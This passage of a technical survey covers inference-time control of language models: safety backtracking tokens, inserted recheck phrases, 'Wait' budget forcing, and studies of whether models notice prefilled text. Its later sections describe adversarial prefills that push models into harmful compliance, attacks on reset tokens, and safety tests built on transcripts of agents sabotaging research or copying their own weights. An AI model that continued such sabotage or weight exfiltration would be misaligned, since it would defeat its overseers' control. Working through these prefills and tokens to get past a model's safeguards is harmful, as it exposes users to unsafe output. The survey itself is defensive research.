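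The method did less well on a reasoning model. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. The model replied safely to 84.4% of harmful requests after reset training and 96.8% after reinforcement learning. When the reasoning started from a flawed passage, the figures were 67.5% and 79.2%. Reset training did better on two tests with disguised requests, but it made the model slightly less helpful on harmless requests.

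Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, scored 99.7% and 98.7% on the first two measures without any special token. During training, it starts some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage and rewards a good final answer. The researchers were comparing their own method with a rival, though two of them had also worked on the reset token. Reset training also used supervised examples and DPO instead of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the token from that of the training method.

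### Replacing only the faulty passage

A reset discards a lot of good text if the fault is one offensive comment in several pages of code. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to correct just the faulty passage. The model writes a marker, an exact copy of the passage, a second marker and a replacement. The copy identifies the text to replace, but a fault of 40 tokens takes another 40 to copy. Each safety policy can have its own pair of markers.

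Sel and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B to generate 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer turns harmful and is then corrected. They trained the smaller models to produce the markers, the copy and the replacement when an answer turned harmful. The training data also included general instructions and the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

On 100 replies that began helpfully and then turned toxic, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a model with reset training in 45%, and the BSAFE model in 9%. This test favors BSAFE because the examples resemble its training data. On a separate set of 300 harmful prompts with the start of a reply supplied, the rate still fell from 61.0% to 5.7%.

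Scores on GSM8K and MATH changed by at most half a point, which Sel and colleagues took as evidence that the method doesn't reduce usefulness. But the models had trained on questions from both benchmarks, so these scores couldn't show a decline elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later paper by Sel and mostly the same colleagues, found such a decline on ordinary chat prompts. In 71.8% of comparisons, a stronger model preferred a standard instruction-tuned model's answers to those of a model trained on the BSAFE data. The later paper attributes this to the generic, low-quality answers in that data.

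### Training on the model's own errors

The new method replaces the copied passage with two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. It used an average of 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

To make the data, the researchers started with good answers written by the model they were about to train, and inserted a harmful passage where it fitted the context. They therefore knew exactly how many tokens to delete, and the rest of the original answer served as the correct continuation. With this recipe, called BSAFE+, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard one, so answer quality was almost unchanged. (The paper's formula for the training input omits the harmful passage. Anyone reproducing the method should include it, or the model will learn to issue the command before there is anything to delete.)

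These 300,000 examples still contain only inserted faults. In a second stage, the model writes its own replies, and a language model acting as critic looks for violations and checks any deletion. The reward depends on the whole reply:

| What the model wrote | Reward |
|---|---|
| A safe reply with no deletion | +1 |
| A violation that it didn't delete | −1 |
| A deletion of harmless text | −0.5 |
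| A deletion of a violation, then a good continuation | +1 |
| A deletion of a violation, then an unsafe or poor continuation | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should become. Suppose a passage has probability $q$ of being a violation, and the model can always repair a violation. Deleting the passage earns $q - 0.5(1-q)$ on average, and keeping it earns $(1-q) - q$. The two are equal at $q = 3/7$, so the model should delete any passage with more than about a 43% chance of being a violation. If the penalty for a needless deletion were 2 points instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 60%.

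The table gives the share of harmful replies across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning without deletion | BSAFE+ data only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 24–28% | 22–25% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted partway through a reply | 68–81% | 61–72% | 3–6% | 3–7% |

The second stage made no difference on inserted faults, which the BSAFE+ data already covered. It helped on the first test, where the model had to catch its own errors.

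Most of that benefit came from models repairing errors they had already written. When the researchers banned the deletion tokens in one trained model, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without deletion. The reward encourages this because a violation followed by a good repair scores the same as a reply that was safe from the start.

The critic didn't have to be very accurate. Using one that was 82% accurate instead of about 98% raised the rate on harmful questions only to 2–4%. Scores on four academic benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the original models' scores. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

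Other researchers divide the work in the same way for different purposes. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to produce a backtracking token after reasoning errors, using examples that contain part of a correct solution, a wrong step and the token. Zhang and colleagues expected such errors to be harder to recognize than unsafe text. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the model uses special tokens to mark reasoning steps it no longer needs, and the engine removes those steps from the KV cache.

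### Where the deleted text goes

The backspace in SequenceMatch removes a token from the cache as well as the text. The reset token and the numbered deletion command leave the faulty text in the model's context, and a filter hides it from the user. These two methods don't rewind the model's state, so they also work for models with recurrent layers, whose state is hard to restore. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failed draft can help the model write a safer second reply.

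The hidden text still takes up context and influences everything after it. It can also slow down the next turn of a conversation. If the client sends back only the visible reply, the text stops matching the cache where the hidden text was removed, and the engine has to recompute everything after that point.

Streaming is easier with numbered deletions than with resets. A buffer as long as the largest possible deletion keeps deleted text off the screen, but a reset can come at any point in a reply, so no fixed buffer is always long enough.

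### Setting the strictness

Because the reset command is a token, the engine can make the model reset more or less often by adding a bias to that token's logit. Small changes matter because the model could write the token at every position. If the chance of a needless reset is 0.0002 per token, about 10% of 500-token replies will contain at least one. A bias of 2 raises this to about 52%, and a bias of −2 lowers it to about 1%.

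On their safety prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that resets delayed the first useful token by an average of one second and reduced throughput by about 12%. A bias of −5 on the reset token removed most of the delay and throughput loss and left safety at a similar level. A bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe replies to about 3%, which was still below the comparison model's 5.2%, even though this bias divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million. Either the training had also made the first drafts safer, or the model was nearly certain about some resets.

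Separate tokens for each type of fault allow finer control. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage by training Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with a "refuse" or "respond" token. The engine chose "refuse" whenever its probability exceeded a threshold. With a single refusal token, a threshold of 0.1 raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. With five category-specific refusal tokens, applying the same threshold to two of them raised correct refusals in those categories from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

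Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who needs to turn off a rule against medical information. But the operator should control these settings, because users who can type the tokens into a prompt or change their logits can switch off the protection.

### A trained token or an external checker

A model trained to emit a backtracking token needs no second model during generation, but it does require extra training beforehand. An external checker adds computation to every reply, although a probe can handle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

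External checkers are much easier to update than a trained backtracking token. An operator can add a banned phrase in minutes, while changing the policy for a trained token requires new examples and more training. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the model's ability to backtrack. Sel and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the probabilities of the backtracking tokens close to their original values wherever the original model was likely to use them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies in 7.7% of tests that supplied the start of the reply, compared with 80.3% for a method that protected only the first few tokens.

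Whether a trained model or an external checker is better at catching unanticipated faults depends on the fault. A trained model can recognize a new wording of an insult that a string rule would miss, but it can't run a program or look up a column name in a database, as an external checker can.

An attack that misleads a model may also stop it from producing the reset token it was trained to use. Even so, four types of attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 2.6% to 37.0% of the time with the token, compared with 62.5% to 85.0% without it. The most successful type used long prompts unlike those in the training data. An external checker that reads only the reply isn't exposed to the attacker's prompt, but an attacker can still try to get the model to write harmful text that the checker doesn't recognize.

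A trained deletion token also depends on the model's judgment of its own writing, which may be too generous. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches. The models rated working patches above faulty ones 99% of the time when the patches appeared in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated each patch in the same reply in which they had written it. The bias was weak or absent for text from other sources, so testing a detector only on inserted faults can overstate how well it works. These models had no training with deletion tokens, and training on a model's own errors may reduce the bias.

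A service can use both kinds of detector. If the external checker finds a fault that the model missed, the controller can force the deletion token, and the model can then continue as it was trained to. This combination needs its own test, because the model would be responding to a deletion token that it didn't generate. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, separates detection from correction without deleting anything. A recognizer monitors the model's internal state and, when it detects a risk, switches on a small set of extra weights trained to steer the reply back to safe text.

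## After each token: inserting text into the output

When a controller deletes a faulty passage, the model's second attempt starts from the same text as the first. The controller can also insert text, such as a reminder or a prompt to check the result, and let the model continue from there, which is called token injection. It works like a response prefill, except that the controller can choose what to insert and where after seeing part of the reply.

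### The procedure

```
phrase = encode(text to insert)       # once, with the model's own tokenizer
used   = 0
after each token:
    if the trigger matches and used < limit:
        optionally cut the text, KV cache and saved state back to before the trigger
        append phrase to the text
        logits = forward_pass(phrase, cache)    # one pass for all its tokens
        used   = used + 1
        sample the next token from these logits
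```

The forward pass also adds the phrase to the cache. A phrase of 20 tokens takes about as long to process as one ordinary decoding step. The model usually takes far longer to write its response to the phrase.

The trigger should match characters rather than token IDs, because the tokenizer may write a marker such as "####" as one token or several, or join it to a line break. The number of insertions must be limited because a model that has rechecked its answer will normally write the answer marker again, which would trigger another insertion. If a grammar is active, the controller must also advance the grammar past the inserted phrase.

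How the phrase is split into tokens can change what the model writes next. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) compares several ways of feeding the fixed parts of a JSON reply to a 2-billion-parameter model. With the tokenizer's own split, 95% of the values matched the model's unconstrained answers, versus 93% with an arbitrary split. In one case the model wrote "Just-Luc" instead of "Jean-Luc". The end of the phrase needs the same care as the end of a prefill.

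### A recheck that corrected one answer

A developer at Concordance, the company behind Quote, tried token injection on Llama 3.1 8B with questions from GSM8K. In one of them, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 pages a week, then 6 by 52 to get 312. It had left out "twice". The correct calculation is

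$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 52 = 624$$

GSM8K solutions put "####" before the final answer, so the controller watched for that marker. When it appeared, the controller deleted it and inserted a sentence about accounting for all the information in the problem, followed by "Upon revisiting,". Without the deletion, a program that reads the answer after "####" would have found the inserted text instead. In this second run, the model had again reached 312 before the insertion. It then counted two letters to each friend, got 12 pages a week and 624 a year, and answered 624.

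The phrase contained no numbers and didn't mention the letters, so the model did the corrected calculation itself. But the developer had written the phrase after seeing that the model had missed a detail, and a controller in ordinary use wouldn't have that information.

The developer also reported that the method didn't scale. Inserting "Upon revisiting" led the model to express doubt about correct answers, perhaps because those words often introduce a change of mind in ordinary writing. After trying other wordings for a couple of hours, the team settled on "Before giving our final answer, let's double check our reasoning:". This stopped the model from disputing correct answers, but it also caught fewer errors.

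### When a recheck lowers accuracy

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without the insertion, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the insertion fixes, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)f - ab$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.80, $f$ is 0.15 and $b$ is 0.05. Out of 100 answers, the insertion fixes 3 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 4 of the 80 correct ones, so accuracy falls by one point. This happens even though the insertion is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a correct one. To break even, that ratio has to be

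$$\frac{f}{b} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Accuracy without the insertion | Ratio $f/b$ needed to break even | Highest tolerable $b$ if $f$ is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15% |
| 80% | 4 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.15% |

As a model improves, it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to break. The remaining errors are probably harder to fix, which also lowers $f$. A better model may be less likely to change a correct answer, but $b$ would have to fall at least as fast as the error rate to compensate.

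Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain either. Llama 3 8B solved 28.8% of MATH-500 without checks, so the ratio needed for a gain was only 0.4. But with the step-by-step checks in Gupta and Kumar's comparison, it failed at least 45 of the 144 problems it had solved without them.

### Inserting only where an error is likely

An answer marker triggers the insertion in every reply. A detector can make it more selective. If a share $\pi$ of the passages it flags really are wrong, $\pi$ replaces $1-a$ in the formula, and the insertion raises accuracy when

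$$\pi > \frac{b}{f+b}$$

With the earlier values of $f$ and $b$, the threshold is 25%. Inserting the phrase in every reply is the same as using a detector with 20% precision, which is below this threshold.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Four models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Theron cut solutions off at that step, set the stated confidence to either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue, then did the same after correct steps in sound solutions. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer, and the precision a detector needs before setting the confidence to 10% is better than setting it to 95%.

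| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 44.6% |

A detector that is right half the time would therefore help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral. These thresholds are slightly too low for a controller that chooses between inserting text and leaving the output unchanged. Llama recovered from 13.4% of wrong steps when its own stated confidence was left in place, compared with 10.6% with the 95% tag. If the two tags have the same effect after correct steps, which Theron didn't test, Llama's threshold rises to about 64%.

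A direct statement worked better on errors. After "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error" (with the appropriate number), Llama recovered 35.2% of the time and Phi-4 43.0%. But Theron didn't try this sentence after correct steps, so the precision it needs is unknown. It could do more damage there, since it would assert an error that doesn't exist.

Theron also tested a prompt that told the models to re-examine their work whenever the stated confidence was below 50%. With the 10% tag, Llama's recovery rate rose to 32.5%, but its success after correct steps fell to 53.4%, so the threshold barely moved, to 58.9%. Phi-4's threshold dropped to 20.5%, but based on only 25 faulty solutions and 18 sound ones. All these results come from problems that the tested model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. On easier problems, an insertion might break fewer correct answers.

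The models' stated confidence was a poor detector of errors. It still averaged 95% to 99.9% at the first wrong step, and it dropped by 10 points or more at only 8.7% of Llama's errors and no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. A controller therefore needs another signal, such as a program that checks the arithmetic or a separate model trained to score each step. Even if that signal falsely flagged only 5% of correct steps, it would interrupt 23% of solutions before they reached a first error at step six.

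### Making a model reason for longer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used insertion to control how long a model reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Whenever the model was about to write the marker that ends its reasoning, the controller blocked the marker and appended "Wait". In their example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

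Muennighoff and colleagues call this method budget forcing. With it, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more correct answers out of 30. They also compared several words to insert, blocking the end marker twice each time.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker blocked, nothing inserted | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
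| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm". Blocking the marker without inserting a word lowered the other two scores by 2.8 and 2.5 points, so the inserted word seems to help the model use the extra space. The gains levelled off after six insertions, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

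Later work found less benefit. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the s1 model's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Accuracy increased with reasoning length overall, mainly because the experiments included runs that the controller had cut short, which scored badly. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tests "Wait" on a model that had learned to reason within a fixed length. The model used more tokens but didn't regain the ability to benefit from them.

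Long reasoning can also be a sign that the model has made mistakes. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled until the reasoning fitted a length limit, accuracy was higher for shorter limits. They suggest that short solutions are often on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes that the model has to correct. If so, making a good short solution longer won't improve it.

The trigger can also be more selective. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues monitor the output of models not specially prompted to reason, and insert a set phrase to stop them from ending their reasoning too early. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a logits processor that replaces the end marker with "wait" at most once per reply. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) studies the effect of reasoning length by inserting text repeatedly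 until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens, when the controller allows the end marker.

### Suppressing "Wait" instead

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that banning "Wait" and similar words did little harm in large reasoning models, which is unexpected if adding "Wait" helps. Their method, NoWait, masks tokens instead of inserting them. They collected words that often start a new round of reasoning, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but" and "check", and found every vocabulary token that contains one of them. After removing accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh", they gave the remaining tokens a large negative logit.

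The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

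Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a two-point difference is three answers out of 150. Accuracy probably stayed about the same while the reasoning became shorter.

The ban reduced accuracy more in other models. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think these models depend more on the usual structure of the text they imitated. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, produced 60% less text on one benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

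The results from s1 and NoWait are compatible. The s1 controller adds a recheck just as the model is about to stop, while many of the rechecks that NoWait removes repeat earlier work. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B went through essentially the same algebra five times. With the words banned, it still discarded a false root and checked its solution in both original equations. The ban removes the usual way of introducing a check, but the model can still make one. The accounting formula also suggests that many rechecks add little, because a model that solves over 90% of AMC problems will mostly be rechecking correct answers.

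A blanket ban also blocks useful corrections made before the model has an answer. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a more selective method, similar to proxy tuning. It runs a small model with two instructions, one to be brief and one to double-check every step, and uses the difference between their logits to adjust the large model's. While the large model is still working toward an answer, both versions of the small model predict that the derivation will continue, so the difference has almost no effect. After the first answer, the adjustment lowers the probability of words that open another check. This works even for problems the small model can't solve, because whether the next sentence starts another check depends largely on the form of the text.

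Counting the word "wait" is a crude way to measure rechecking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which also aims to reduce excessive checking, counts a sentence as rechecking only if it tests something the model has already stated, so it includes "Let me double-check the arithmetic here" but not "Let me think again."

A controller can also insert the end marker itself. Muennighoff and colleagues do this when the reasoning reaches a maximum length, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The translation system's logits processor starts making a line break and the end marker more likely at about 95% of the limit, and forces both only at the limit. After a forced end marker, the model may continue reasoning in the answer section, with another "Wait", and then write a second end marker. This happens more often when the controller cuts off more of the reasoning. A program that treats everything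 after the first marker as the answer may therefore show users leftover reasoning.

### Inserting text that never reaches the reply

An inserted phrase normally stays in the text and affects everything after it. *Any-Depth Alignment* avoids this by working in a side branch. It repeats the control tokens that open the model's turn, where safety training has the most effect:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the controller forks the generation and reuses the KV cache.
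2. It inserts the opening tokens in the branch and lets the model write up to 20 more.
3. If the branch contains a refusal, the controller returns the refusal and stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original reply as if nothing had happened.

When replies already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B alone refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time across four datasets. With the inserted tokens, it refused 79% to 94% of the time. A second version, which only applies a linear classifier to the activations at the inserted tokens, detected 99.7% to 100% of these replies.

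The generated version can only bring out refusals that the model has learned to write. It did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, while the classifier still caught nearly everything. However, the classifier needs access to activations and some training examples.

On seven ordinary benchmarks, the false alarm rate was at most 0.6% for the generated version and 1.8% for the classifier. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking questions, it was 6.2% for the generated version and 0.4% for the classifier. These rates aren't directly comparable with the unmodified model's 14.0% refusal rate on the same questions, because they count only the refusals triggered by the method's checks, not those the model would have written anyway.

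In the generated version, a 20-token branch every 100 tokens adds about 20% more tokens. The classifier's check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, because it reuses the cache. A separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a reply of 10,000 tokens. Harmful text can still reach a reader between two checks unless the service holds it back. The researchers also suggest inserting the tokens just before an agent carries out an action, where a single check could prevent the harm.

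### Where to insert

Some tokens determine the outcome of a whole reply. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called Forking Paths Analysis to find them. At each position in a finished reply, the technique substitutes the most likely alternative tokens, generates several continuations from each, and records the final answers. Weighting these answers by the tokens' probabilities shows how likely each outcome was at that point. A statistical test then finds the positions where these likelihoods change suddenly.

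In one example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. Llama 3.2 3B calculated the cost correctly, then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". A 3% profit was still a likely answer before the word "loss", but nearly all continuations after it ended with a 3% loss.

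Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model toward the correct answer by adding a fixed vector to its activations, starting at different positions. Steering worked fairly well when it started before "loss" and almost never when it started after. Across positions, steering success correlated with the original probability of the correct answer (0.57). A controller that acts after such a token may therefore need to backtrack past it. In this example, it could delete "loss" and insert a neutral word such as "difference".

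The evidence is limited to one small model and four questions, and it concerns activation steering, not inserted text. In Concordance's example, a phrase inserted at the end changed the answer even though the model had made its mistake several lines earlier. An explicit prompt to recheck may make the model reconsider an answer when a fixed steering vector can't, but these experiments don't compare the two.

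Forking Paths Analysis takes too much computation to run during generation. With 200 positions, 5 alternatives at each, 30 continuations per alternative and an average of 100 tokens per continuation, a single reply requires 3 million tokens. Zur and colleagues used ten questions to test a linear probe that needs less computation and predicts the distribution of outcomes from the model's current activations. Its predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.11 from the sampled distribution. The divergence was 0.19 for a probe that used a different model's activations on the same text, so the model's own activations contain some information about the outcome that the text alone doesn't provide. A controller could run such a probe at every token and insert its phrase while several answers are still likely. It could also backtrack to a point where the prediction changed suddenly.

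## How models respond to text they did not write

Response prefills, forced tokens and inserted phrases put text in the model's turn that the model didn't sample. Researchers call such text off-policy, where the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. The network processes this text like any other, and nothing in the token list or the KV cache shows that the model didn't sample it.

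Still, the evidence that somebody inserted them is available to the network. Just before each token, it computed how likely that token was. Let $p$ be the probability of a text under the model and $q$ its probability under the person or program that really wrote it. Seeing the text multiplies the odds of an insertion by

$$\frac{q(\text{text})}{p(\text{text})} = \prod_t \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

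If each token in a 20-token sentence is twice as likely under its real author as under the model, the whole sentence is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under that author. A sentence in a slightly wrong style can therefore be as strong evidence that the model didn't write it as one bizarre word. A perfect reasoner could make full use of this evidence, but models fall well short of that.

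### Swapped words in the Quote playground

Quote's developers offer a playground in which a user can have the controller replace a chosen word whenever the model generates it. One of them describes several runs in a blog post, *Quote*. In one run, the prompt was for a cat fact and the controller changed "Cats" to "Lizards". The model invented a partnership in which geckos ride on the backs of hunting cats and rid them of fleas and ticks. In another run, the prompt was about oranges and the reply had to start with "The Audi R8". The model completed the name with "e-tron" and treated the car as one of several named after fruits.

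Another user asked whether 2 + 2 = 4 and had the controller turn each "4" into "3". The model kept apologizing and trying again. Eventually it produced wrong answers of its own, such as 3.7, and apologized for those too. By then its context was full of wrong sums followed by apologies, a pattern a language model would tend to continue. The prompt also included instructions to keep writing until it got the answer right and to admit failure, so the apologies aren't good evidence that it noticed the swap.

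In a fourth run, the controller replaced "angry" with "garnished", and the model still spelled out A-N-G-R-Y correctly. The blog post suggests that two systems were operating independently, one of which had the answer. A simpler explanation is that the controller looked only for the whole word, so it did not change the separate letters.

These anecdotes come from single runs and were chosen because they were fun to read. The developer also checked the model's activations for signs that it recognized inserted text. One feature, labeled as relating to an invasive species, activated consistently on inserted tokens. But the examples behind that label were mostly broken grammar and special characters, so the feature may respond to any odd text.

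### Detection and resistance

A model that rejects inserted text may have recognized it as foreign, or may just disagree with it. To distinguish the two, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used low-stakes questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They phrased each of 1,527 questions in seven ways and kept only those that the tested model answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 stable preferences for Claude Opus 4.5. They therefore knew what the model would normally say, and the topics were unlikely to trigger its safety training.

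They inserted text in three places:

- at the start of the reasoning, breaking off mid-sentence
- at the start of the answer, breaking off after about 25 words
- in an earlier turn, as a complete reply, after which the user asked for a final answer

Claude didn't accept text in its real reasoning block, so the first method used a visible thinking tag in the reply, which is an imperfect substitute.

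After the model continued from the inserted text, the researchers asked it whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. They counted "not me" as detection. They counted a final position that differed from the inserted one as resistance, whether or not the model mentioned an insertion. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its preference.

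| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text it had written. The question came after the continuation and may have prompted the recognition, so the middle column doesn't show that the model knowingly followed foreign text. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

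Style mainly affected whether models detected inserted text, while disagreement mainly affected whether they resisted it. Having another model rephrase the inserted text multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7 but barely changed its resistance. Its odds of resistance were 32 times as high when the text argued against its preference as when the text argued for it, but its odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. Four of the eight models almost never detected inserted text. DeepSeek V3 accepted every insertion in pirate dialect as its own, while Opus 4.5 rejected 93% of them.

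The 9% to 35% range is a low estimate, because some other ways of asking produced higher rates. With the most effective one, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning. Its score fell for all three places when the question didn't mention tampering. Warning the model in the system prompt raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also made it back away from 12% of its own earlier replies, up from 1%.

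The model's explanations are less reliable than its answers. When it explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible thinking tag. But the untampered replies printed in the paper contain the same tag, so the tag alone can't explain how the model told inserted reasoning from its own.

On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of inserted reasoning, up from 49%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, fell from 67% to 53% (chance is 50%). It tended to treat the bad argument as a leading question or as its own mistake. Strong resistance therefore doesn't show that a model has recognized an insertion.

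### Transcripts of agents at work

Some safety tests give a model a transcript of an agent that has already begun to sabotage research or copy its own weights, and check whether the model continues. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 said the earlier turns weren't its own in 88% of these transcripts. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a transcript as foreign, the test doesn't show what it would do after drifting into the same actions itself. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny having written such turns.

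Genuine transcripts existed for ordinary work, and the results there depended on the task. With the plainest question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%, respectively.

Some of the apparent recognition came from irrelevant clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models claimed programming work as their own more often when it succeeded than when it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". The testing software had also added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. In chats, removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attributions by 24 percentage points.

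To compare models fairly, the researchers also gave 14 of them the same conversations, with some assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best and would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the models were simply told to continue, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replacement, and they rarely did.

Because the newest Claude models reject response prefills, outside researchers can repeat only the tests that replace complete earlier turns.

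### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They started the models' replies with text intended to make them comply with harmful requests, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the supplied text had changed whether the reply was safe, the models described about a quarter of the replies as intended.

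That figure overstates how well the models recognize their own replies, because they also denied writing about half the replies they had written without interference. A fairer measure is the gap between the share of its own replies a model claimed and the share of prefilled ones it claimed. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming 87% of its own replies and 13% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, or claimed prefilled replies more often than their own.

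Much of the gap seems to come from models judging the content rather than recognizing who wrote it. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of several models to remove the activation direction most closely tied to refusals, the gap almost disappeared. Removing random directions also narrowed it in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The clearest result is for Gemma 3 27B, where the gap was 17.6 points after removing a random direction and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction. When the inserted opening was harmless, the gap vanished in the Qwen models but remained in the Gemma models, so the explanation doesn't fit every model family.

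The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen models nearly always answered no, even for prefilled replies they would disown under the first question. Training on the first question widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second question. The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful opening. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening output with an independent checker because a model's own report isn't reliable enough.

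### A forced word and an altered past

A model could judge whether it meant to write a word by rereading the prompt and working out what it would have said, or by using traces of its earlier prediction that remain in the activations. The Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models use these traces.

In each trial, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but added a vector for "bread" to the activations at positions before the forced word. To get this vector, Lindsey recorded the activations when a user asked about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words.

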